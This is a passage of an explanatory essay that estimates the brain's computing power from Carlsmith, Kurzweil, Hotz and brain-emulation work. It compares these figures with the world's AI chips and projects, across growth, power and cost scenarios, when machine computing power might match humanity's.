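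The program must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, so 10¹¹ neurons would again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper end would be enough to run a simple version of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to think this much detail is unnecessary.

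The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. Hotz once allowed for it by tripling his figure to 60 petaFLOPS, because training an artificial network takes about three times as much arithmetic per example as running it. Carlsmith was very unsure but thought that learning could fit within the same range as signalling. Many of the changes involved in learning are slow, and a program can update a slow process less often.

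The brain also has chemical messengers that spread widely, cells other than neurons that send signals, and weak electric fields. Carlsmith accepted that these may matter to thought but doubted that they would add much to the computation required, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

He found the reasons to expect a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. Neurons are noisy, and many carry overlapping information, so a program might model a group of them together. The brain also had to be made of living cells, fit in a small volume and run on little energy, and it evolved without ever being redesigned from scratch.

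Counting small parts can also overstate how much computation a machine performs. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, each of which could switch more than a billion times a second. Counting every possible switch as an operation would give about 10²⁰ operations a second, 100,000 times the chip's actual speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If neuroscientists are making a similar mistake about synapses, even an estimate of 10¹³ operations a second for the brain could be too high.

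### If neurons are more complicated

All of this assumes that a fairly simple program can stand in for a neuron. In *brain vs deep learning singularity* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's calculation leaves out much of what goes on inside each cell. Proteins process information even in a neuron that does not fire, and neurons change which genes they use to suit the task. He thought these processes could add several orders of magnitude to the estimate.

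Part of the answer is again speed, since a process that changes once a minute needs 6,000 times fewer updates than one that changes every ten milliseconds. The objection succeeds only if a program has to track huge numbers of proteins separately instead of summarising their combined effect on the neuron's spikes.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested the complexity of a neuron more directly in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. Predicting this accurately required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed one kind of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

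Carlsmith discussed an earlier version of this work and noted that it could suggest about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, or 10,000 times the most he had allowed per neuron.

But the experiment did not find the smallest network that would work. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same neuron model using about 8,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the earlier network used millions. If the computation required falls in proportion, the estimate for the whole brain drops about a thousandfold, to roughly 10¹⁸.

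The total is also probably several times too high because it assumes that every neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a large cortical neuron. Only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum. A person might also think just as well if some of their neurons' spikes came a few milliseconds early or late, in which case the program would not have to predict each spike.

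These replies weaken the case for 10²¹ much more than the case for 10¹⁸. The experiment is good evidence that a large cortical neuron does more than add up weighted inputs, and it makes the top of Carlsmith's range, or a somewhat higher figure, more plausible. It does not show that a machine needs this complexity to do what people do.

### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. It scales up the computation the computer needs for that job to estimate the figure for the whole brain, without modelling neurons.

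Researchers often base estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it fairly well. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that it performs the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. But the retina also adjusts to changing light and anticipates movement. Artificial networks that predict its output more fully might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith was very unsure of this.

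The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the artificial networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. These ranges are too wide to rule out many estimates of the brain's computation. Scaling up from the retina may also mislead because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

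Carlsmith's other example was the visual cortex, which processes what the retina sends. The program EfficientNet-B2 can sort photographs into a thousand categories, such as dog breeds, using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Two guesses are needed to get from there to a whole brain. One is how much more computation a program would need to recognise images as well as people do, since EfficientNet-B2 knows fewer categories and makes mistakes that no person would. The other is what share of the brain does this particular job. Carlsmith called his own guesses "very made-up":

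| Guess | Extra computation to match people | Share of the brain used | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 0.1% to 1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 100 times | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1,000 times | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, a program as good as a person would need 100 × 10¹⁰, or 10¹², FLOP/s. If 0.1% of the brain does this work, the whole brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

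The engineer Eric Drexler used the same kind of reasoning in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), comparing several narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that a machine with one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ FLOPS) exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

Language models now allow a comparison across a much broader set of abilities. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and writes 50 tokens a second. At two operations per weight, it needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, plus some computation to process the earlier text. These figures are illustrative because companies do not publish the size of their leading models, but a model ten times larger would still need only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Such a model writes far faster than any person and can do much of an office worker's desk work. It does not move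 a body or see the world continuously, and nobody knows what share of the brain its work corresponds to. Even so, language models are stronger evidence for the lower brain estimates than anything Carlsmith had in 2020.

### The energy limit

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much ordinary computing that can pay for. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, holds that erasing one bit of information takes at least

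k × T × ln 2

joules of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases bits, because the computer overwrites old numbers with new ones. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If each erased eight bits, the limit would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and with the multiplying circuits in today's chips it would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

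An ordinary computer might need more FLOP/s than this limit suggests to match a brain, because in theory the brain could carry out long computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thought this unlikely, and several of the experts he consulted were confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOPs needed to match it.

The brain's energy use also suggests that it operates far below the limit. If 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second and account for all 20 watts, each spike uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Each arriving spike would have to trigger an enormous amount of computing for the brain to come close to 10²¹.

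### Communication between neurons

Computers spend much of their time and energy moving data, and brains may too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a test in which a supercomputer follows links through a huge random network. AI Impacts counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed, and estimates the brain's performance at 0.18 × 10¹⁴ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

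The eight supercomputers that AI Impacts examined had fairly similar ratios of arithmetic to communication, of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, a brain would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This method counts the same spikes as the mechanistic method but assumes 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The higher figure comes from how engineers chose to balance computation and communication in supercomputers. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar balance, and brains may well be balanced differently. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing power of civilisations, cites a finding that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication. If the brain mainly communicates, applying a supercomputer's ratio overestimates how much the brain computes.

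Paul Christiano got a much lower figure from a different comparison. He estimated that the brain can move information no better than a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. If the brain is also no better at arithmetic, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to match it. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail and hoped that others would develop the method.

### Carlsmith's answer and his doubts

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Hotz's figure of 20 petaFLOPS per person is 20 times Carlsmith's central figure, but still within the range Carlsmith found plausible.

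"More likely than not" could mean little better than an even chance, and he spread the rest of his probability over a very wide range of higher figures. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that experts disagree. In the full report, he added that the people he interviewed were not a representative sample. He found many of them through his professional connections or other interviewees' recommendations, and he thought this might have tilted the group towards lower estimates.

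Kurzweil's figure also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which in practice may be harder to provide than arithmetic. Twenty H100 chips can supply 20 petaFLOPS, but storing a 16-bit number for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 200 terabytes, which would fill 2,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A program that does the brain's work with fewer stored numbers would reduce this problem.

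Other researchers have since built on Carlsmith's estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that the hardest tasks need about as much computation as a human brain. It raises his figure by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is highly efficient, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is close to Hotz's figure, but the model allows for it to be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and uses the brain only as a rough yardstick. Neither work includes new measurements of the brain, so their agreement with Carlsmith is not independent support for his estimate.

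### Copying a brain or matching what it does

Much higher figures come from people who want to copy a brain. In 2008 Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works. They held a workshop whose participants considered three levels of detail most plausible, and AI Impacts lists the cost of each for a human brain:

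| Level of detail | What the program follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Spikes and the strength of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Electric currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals throughout each cell | 10²⁵ |

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory itself, or report that it had none.

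A machine that only has to do a person's job can use whatever method takes the least computation. It doesn't need that person's memories or anything like their neurons. An emulation can't use most shortcuts, because it has to reproduce the brain's way of reaching an answer as well as the answer.

The computing power needed to simulate something in physical detail is a poor guide to how much computing it does. According to a comment on AI Impacts' page, simulating a few large molecules among a couple of thousand smaller ones takes a powerful computer, yet those molecules do less useful computing than a Z80, a simple 1970s processor that almost any modern chip can imitate perfectly.

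The energy limit is another reason to think the brain performs fewer than 10²⁵ ordinary FLOP/s. A computer running at that rate would need at least 28 kilowatts at body temperature, even if each FLOP erased only one bit and no energy was wasted, whereas a brain uses 20 watts. Most of the operations in such a detailed emulation would presumably go into reproducing the chemistry of living cells, and little of that chemistry may matter to the brain's computation.

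Kurzweil drew the same distinction in 2005. His estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second was for matching what the brain's regions do. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that for emulating the brain, he multiplied 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations per event and got 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

When a program updates its neurons and synapses can greatly change how much computation it needs to simulate the same brain at the same level of detail. Many simulations update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 10¹⁸ updates a second, already as large as Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, though the reduction is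 smaller when many neurons fire at once.

Estimates at the more detailed levels also contain plain mistakes. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) puts a fruit fly's brain at 10⁹ FLOP/s if the program simulates only the network, and at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ if it uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The higher figure, which is more than Carlsmith thinks a human brain probably needs, is wrong. The paper multiplies the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed for one neuron by the 10⁹ operations of the network estimate, when it should have multiplied by the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. That would give about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The same calculation for 86 billion human neurons gives 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range.

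Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from the difference between copying a brain and matching its performance. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware needs of emulation "radically uncertain" and quote the 2008 roadmap's full range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Most estimates for matching the brain's performance lie between 10¹³ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Hotz wanted to compare machines' capacity for thinking with people's, so the performance estimates are the relevant ones for his argument. The emulation figures would matter if copying a brain were the only way to build advanced AI, but current AI systems were not built that way.

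### Recent simulations

Computer scientists can now run networks as large as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Lu and colleagues that used about 14,000 graphics chips. Zanichelli's team also estimated the computing resources needed for human-scale models with either very simple or moderately detailed neurons. These models would need a large cluster, but Colossus, the data centre in Tennessee, was large enough when it opened with 100,000 H100s and a peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The models leave out long-term learning, so they could not form new memories.

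*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher figures than Hotz's. It models the brain as a computer of the paper's own design and estimates that computer's performance at between 86 petaFLOPS and 1.72 exaFLOPS. A second method gives 6.24 exaFLOPS. The paper calls the two methods equivalent, but their results differ by a factor of between 4 and 73. The paper also uses 64-bit operations, which take far more circuitry than the 16-bit operations in Hotz's estimate. Its figures reflect the proposed design more than the minimum computing needed to match a person.

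*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The simulation ran at 24.44 petaFLOPS on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. That is close to Hotz's figure of 20 petaFLOPS, but doesn't necessarily confirm it.

The match is a coincidence, because 24.44 petaFLOPS is the speed the supercomputer reached, and a slower machine with enough memory could run the same simulation more slowly. The speed needed to run the brain model in real time is the total number of operations divided by the seconds of brain activity they cover. The main part of a run took about 2,900 seconds, or some 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Keeping pace with a living brain would take 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if the run covered ten seconds of brain activity, or 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if it covered 100 seconds.

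The simulation is more useful as evidence about memory and communication. The part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used has a rated speed of about 2.2 exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, and the program reached only about 1% of that. Each spike needs very little arithmetic, but the computer has to find the right synapses in memory and send the spike to neurons on other processors. The average message was 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several kilobytes, so the program bundles messages and sends some of them early.

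Because memory was scarce, the program can recreate each synapse from a formula whenever it is needed to process a spike, instead of storing it. Carlsmith notes that Eugene Izhikevich used a similar trick in an earlier brain simulation because he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights it required.

That trick works only because the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists do not yet know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain to model it reliably. The program uses scans of real brains to set roughly how many neurons each region has and how strongly the regions connect, but it chooses the individual connections at random. The simulation has as many neurons as a human brain and reproduces some patterns of activity in healthy and epileptic brains, but it has no memories or skills.

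## How the comparison changes with the brain estimate

At the end of September 2026, the world's AI chips had a combined peak speed of about 33 zettaFLOPS (3.3 × 10²² FLOP/s). Estimates of the computing needed to do what a brain does, or to copy one in detail, run from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Dividing the chips' total by these estimates gives a range from about three billion brain-equivalents down to about 0.003.

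| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Basis | H100s for one brain | Brain-equivalents in the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 0.01 | 3.3 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | 1 | 33 million |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Hotz and Kurzweil | 20 | 1.7 million |
| 10¹⁸ | Copying the spikes and synapses | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| 10²² | Copying the electric currents in each neuron | 10 million | 3 |
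| 10²⁵ | Copying the chemistry of each cell | 10 billion | 0.003 |

AI chips already have about 41% as much computing power as all of humanity if we use the lowest estimate for the brain, and 0.02% if we use Hotz's. The last two rows of the table are relevant only to copying a brain.

Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus data centre to reach the computing power of a million H100 chips at the start of October 2026. That would equal about a million human brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, 50,000 by Hotz's, and 1,000 if a brain requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

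AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* did the same division for the end of 2015. It used 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the brain estimates AI Impacts knew of, and found that all the world's hardware could run 200 to 1,500 extra minds. With the same brain estimate, AI chips alone could now run 33,000.

### How long machines would take to catch up

Suppose the machines' total is S today and multiplies by g every year. After t years it will be S × gᵗ. Humanity's total is 8 × 10⁹ × b, where b is the brain estimate. The two are equal when

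t = ln(8 × 10⁹ × b / S) / ln(g).

With Hotz's brain estimate, humanity has 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, about 4,850 times the machines' 3.3 × 10²². Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, machines would catch up in 8.9 years (ln 4,850 / ln 2.6 = 8.49 / 0.956), in 2035. With Hotz's 2023 inputs, the date was 2087, or 2074 with his doubling time corrected. The new date is earlier because twelve doublings remain instead of sixteen, and each now takes about nine months.

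If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the other brain estimates give times of 0.9 years for 10¹³ FLOP/s, 5.7 years for 10¹⁵, 13 years for 10¹⁸, 23 years for 10²² and 30 years for 10²⁵.

The highest brain estimate is a trillion times the lowest, but the resulting dates are only 29 years apart because AI computing power grows exponentially. At 2.6-fold growth a year, it takes 2.4 years to grow tenfold, so each tenfold increase in the brain estimate makes the date 2.4 years later. Using Hotz's figure instead of Carlsmith's makes the date about three years later.

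Errors in the estimate of AI computing power matter even less. The total is plausibly between 25 and 45 zettaFLOPS, and going from one end of that range to the other shifts each date by about seven months. Including the world's phones, PCs, consoles and ordinary servers would make the dates about five months earlier. If chips do useful arithmetic at only 40% of their rated speed, the dates are a year later.

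A 29-year difference still matters for planning, because a government that expected machines to match humanity in 2027 would behave very differently from one that expected it in 2056. But most estimates of the computing power needed to match what a brain does, rather than copy it, give dates within about eleven years of each other.

### The growth rate matters as much

All those dates assume that computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. Other rates change them a great deal:

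| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Years at 1.25-fold a year | 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10¹⁵ | 25 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 38 | 12 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 56 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 10²² | 97 | 31 | 23 | 18 |
| 10²⁵ | 128 | 41 | 30 | 24 |

With Hotz's brain estimate, slowing the growth of computing power from 2.6-fold to 1.25-fold a year adds 29 years, as much as raising the brain estimate a trillionfold at the faster rate. Slower growth also makes the choice of brain estimate matter more. At 1.25-fold a year, computing power takes ten years to grow tenfold, so the highest and lowest brain estimates give dates 124 years apart.

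Hotz's figures imply growth of 1.25-fold a year, and AI Impacts used the same rate for most of its projections. At that rate, with AI Impacts' brain estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and its total for 2015, machines would match 8 billion people between 2085 and 2094. The same brain estimate with today's total of 33 zettaFLOPS and growth of 2.6-fold a year gives 2039. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed rate of future growth. At 1.25-fold a year, the 2015 total would have reached 2 to 17 zettaFLOPS by now, and starting from those figures instead of 33 delays the 2039 date by at most three years.

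Measurements of past growth disagree much less. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. For all the main chipmakers since 2022, it estimated 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. With Hotz's brain estimate, AI computing power would match that of human brains in ten years at 2.3-fold growth and in seven years at 3.3-fold. It is harder to estimate how long any of these rates can last.

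### Power and money

The world's AI data centres need about 36 gigawatts. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the electricity needed per unit keeps falling by a quarter, their power use will multiply by 1.95 each year. The following table gives the power they would need on the day they matched humanity:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Date of the match | Power needed then |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2027 | 67 gigawatts |
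| 10¹⁵ | 2032 | 1,700 gigawatts |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2035 | 13,500 gigawatts |

The United States uses about 480 gigawatts of electricity on average, and the world uses about 3,500. AI would need nearly half of the world's present supply by 2032 under Carlsmith's central estimate, and almost four times the present supply by 2035 under Hotz's. Power companies could plausibly provide enough electricity by the projected date only under the lowest estimate.

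Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is fairly optimistic about electricity supply, because electricity costs little compared with chips and companies that can afford the chips can probably also pay for new gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. If present trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. At America's present share of AI chips, that would mean about 140 gigawatts for AI worldwide, or four times today's figure. Allowing for more efficient chips, computing power could then grow 1.8-fold to 2-fold a year. Even this optimistic forecast implies slower growth than 2.6-fold, and at 2-fold Hotz's match would take twelve years instead of nine.

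Cost sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so spending must double annually for total computing power to grow 2.6-fold. If spending doubled each year and the world economy kept growing at 3%, AI spending would exceed world output in about seven years, nearly two years before machines matched humanity on Hotz's estimate.

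Epoch AI concludes that the leading laboratories could sustain their even faster growth only if AI eventually sped up the economy dramatically. AI could do that, but the economic upheaval would then come before the hardware caught up with human brains, and a date based on the hardware would be too late to serve as a warning.

Spending could also stop rising. Chip makers now add about 28 million H100-equivalents a year. If their customers spent the same amount every year and chips kept improving by 30% a year, AI chips would match humanity's computing power in about a year and a half, assuming 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain. They would take 16 or 17 years at 10¹⁵, 28 years at Hotz's 2 × 10¹⁶ and 43 years at 10¹⁸. Accounting for chips that wear out would add a year or so to the longer waits.

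With Hotz's estimate, constant 2.6-fold growth gives 2035 and flat spending gives 2054. The actual date could fall outside that range, for example if a financial crash cut spending or AI began to design much better chips. But the range reflects the uncertainty better than either date alone. Most of that uncertainty is about investment, so studying the brain cannot reduce it.

Construction plans are an early sign that growth in AI computing power may slow. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion as the next to take the record, with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. That would be growth of only 2.2-fold a year. The evidence is weak because a company could still announce or enlarge a site that opens before then, and because the world's total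 can grow faster than its largest site if companies build more sites.

### Hotz's growth forecast

Hotz forecast in August 2023 that the world's computing power would double every four years. Three years of sales figures are now available to test this.

According to Epoch AI's sales table, AI chip capacity grew from about 644,000 H100-equivalents at the end of June 2023 to 20.2 million in operation at the end of March 2026. That is five doublings in two years and nine months. At Hotz's rate, capacity would have gone through only about two thirds of a doubling in that time.

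The first total includes all chips sold and the second only chips running, so comparing them understates the growth. Gaps in the early sales data have the opposite effect, but Epoch AI thinks the missing makers accounted for less than 10% of production. For Hotz's rate to be right, the true total in June 2023 must have been about 12.5 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly twenty times the number in the table and too large a difference for gaps in the records to explain.

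The more serious objection is that Hotz was forecasting the growth of all machines, and AI chips are the fastest-growing kind. Phones, PCs, game consoles and ordinary servers now have roughly 14 zettaFLOPS between them. If they had the same amount in June 2023, the total including AI chips grew from about 15 zettaFLOPS then to 47 in September 2026, doubling about every two years. If they had only half as much in 2023, the total doubled about every fifteen months. On this fairer test, Hotz's forecast was still too slow, but by a factor of two or three instead of seven.

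That milder conclusion will not last if the computing power of AI chips keeps growing at close to its present rate. AI chips provided a small part of the world's computing power in 2023 and now provide more than two thirds of it, so their growth increasingly determines how fast the total grows. If their computing power grows another 2.6-fold by September 2027 and that of all other machines stays constant, the world total will slightly more than double in that one year.

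The sales table also shows that Hotz underestimated how fast production would grow. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he put the world's production at 0.5 zettaFLOPS a year. If he meant AI chips, that was almost exactly right, since Nvidia and Google's chips added about 526,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.52 zettaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, in the twelve months to June 2023. But he assumed that production would rise only in step with the existing total, by about a quarter each year. In the next twelve months, the same two companies' chips added 2.4 zettaFLOPS. That was more than he thought all the machines in the world had, so it was enough to double his total in less than a year.

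Data from 2023 alone could hardly have shown this. Production had begun to accelerate, with nearly half of that year's 0.52 zettaFLOPS coming in the last three months, but one strong quarter can also be a brief rush. Sales growth has since slowed so much that extending the 2023 rate would also have given a badly wrong estimate.

Human population grew fastest in the 1960s, when it was doubling about every 35 years. Hotz reckoned that machines were "reproducing" about ten times faster than that. AI chips are now doubling nearly fifty times faster than the human population did at its peak rate.

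### A comparison in watts

A human brain is known to use about 20 watts, so 8 billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. Comparing brains with machines by power use does not require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

The 36-gigawatt figure for AI data centres comes from OpenAI's power use. Epoch AI estimated separately that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Those chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so each H100-equivalent needed about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, the 33 million running in September 2026 would need about 50 gigawatts. That estimate is probably too high, because newer chips use less power for the same work and few chips run at full load all the time.

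Human brains use 3 to 4.5 times as much power as AI data centres. By Hotz's estimate, the gap in FLOP/s is 4,850-fold.

The ratio in watts makes the machines look slightly larger relative to brains, because it counts the machines' cooling and wiring but leaves out the bodies that keep brains alive. A resting person uses about 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for everyone, or 16 to 22 times as much as the data centres. Brains alone use eight times as much power as the chips alone, which need about 20 gigawatts. All these gaps are far smaller than Hotz's gap in FLOP/s. If data centres' power use keeps nearly doubling every year, it will pass that of all human brains around the end of 2028.

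Comparing power use shows how efficient the brain would be under each estimate. It doesn't show how much thinking gets done, since a 2-kilowatt electric heater uses as much power as a hundred brains. Today's data centres do about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt. On Hotz's estimate, a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per watt, which makes it about 1,100 times more efficient. On Carlsmith's central figure, it is about 55 times more efficient. If a whole brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, data centres are already nearly twice as efficient as the brain.

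In the same 2023 post, Hotz wrote that the brain seems to be close to the Landauer limit, while silicon is still 10 to 10,000 times away from it. He doubted that engineers would find a way past the limit. But his own numbers put the brain far above it. Twenty watts divided by 20 petaFLOPS is 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, about 340,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Multiplying circuits like those in today's chips erase many bits per operation, which raises the minimum, but the brain's energy use would still be about 500 times higher. If his estimate of the brain is right, physics would allow chips to become far more energy-efficient than brains.

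If the electricity needed for each operation keeps falling by a quarter a year, data centres will match the brain's energy efficiency in about 14 years on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power and 24 years on Hotz's. If governments or shortages held AI to 160 gigawatts, the power that all human brains use together, machines would take equally long to match humanity's total computing power, reaching it around 2040 on Carlsmith's estimate and 2051 on Hotz's.

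## Whether the comparison says when AI becomes transformative

People in the field call AI transformative if it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hotz's comparison is reassuring only if AI needs close to the combined computing power of all human brains to do that. If much less is enough, transformative AI might arrive soon even if machines have thousands of times less computing power than humanity.

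### How people and machines combine their thinking

In the debate, Yudkowsky compared humans to planets, the weaker AIs that might help them to moons, and the strongest AIs to suns. He said that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. A few minutes later, he complained that people are bad at combining their brainpower. Hotz had argued that companies and governments are already superintelligences because they do things no individual can. Yudkowsky disagreed because outsiders can often point out these organizations' mistakes. Hotz was unsure whether humans or AIs work together better, so he treated the two as equal in his calculation the next day.

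There are good reasons to think they aren't equal. People share ideas by talking and writing, and each new person spends about two decades learning what others already know. Every copy of an AI model starts with everything the original learned. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate from October 2025, adds that if millions of copies could also share what they learn at work, they would build up knowledge much faster than people do. But the world's chips belong to competing companies and spend much of their time on unrelated requests, so they don't work together as one mind either.

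Using Hotz's figure of 20 petaFLOPS per person, humanity had about 4,850 times the computing power of the world's AI chips in September 2026. Hotz assumes that machines and people pool their work equally well, but this is a guess, since nobody has measured it. If machines do it a hundred times better, the effective gap is about 50-fold and closes about five years sooner at present growth. The assumption could therefore matter as much as a hundredfold error in the brain estimate.

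The human total also counts everyone, though only a tiny share of human thinking goes into improving AI. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000. At 20 petaFLOPS each, their brains add up to 0.2 zettaFLOPS. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using chips with a combined 1.7 zettaFLOPS or so, more than eight times as much. If AI systems learned to do AI research as well as those people, that ratio would at first matter far more than the ratio of the world's AI computing power to all 8 billion human brains.

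### Running a mind and creating one

Hotz compared how many operations computers and brains perform per second, but training an AI depends on the total number of operations, which a developer can spread over months. The developer has to train the AI only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each person has to grow up and learn individually.

One way to guess how much computation is needed for training is to count the operations a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Hotz's 20 petaFLOPS.

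AI developers have already passed both totals. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI dates the first above 10²⁶ to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4. Developers have probably exceeded that since. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example. That estimate is believable because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

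| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Human lifetimes at 20 petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | over 10²⁵ | over 10 | over 0.5 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | over 10²⁶ | over 100 | over 5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 25 |
| Largest of 2026 | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 | 65 |

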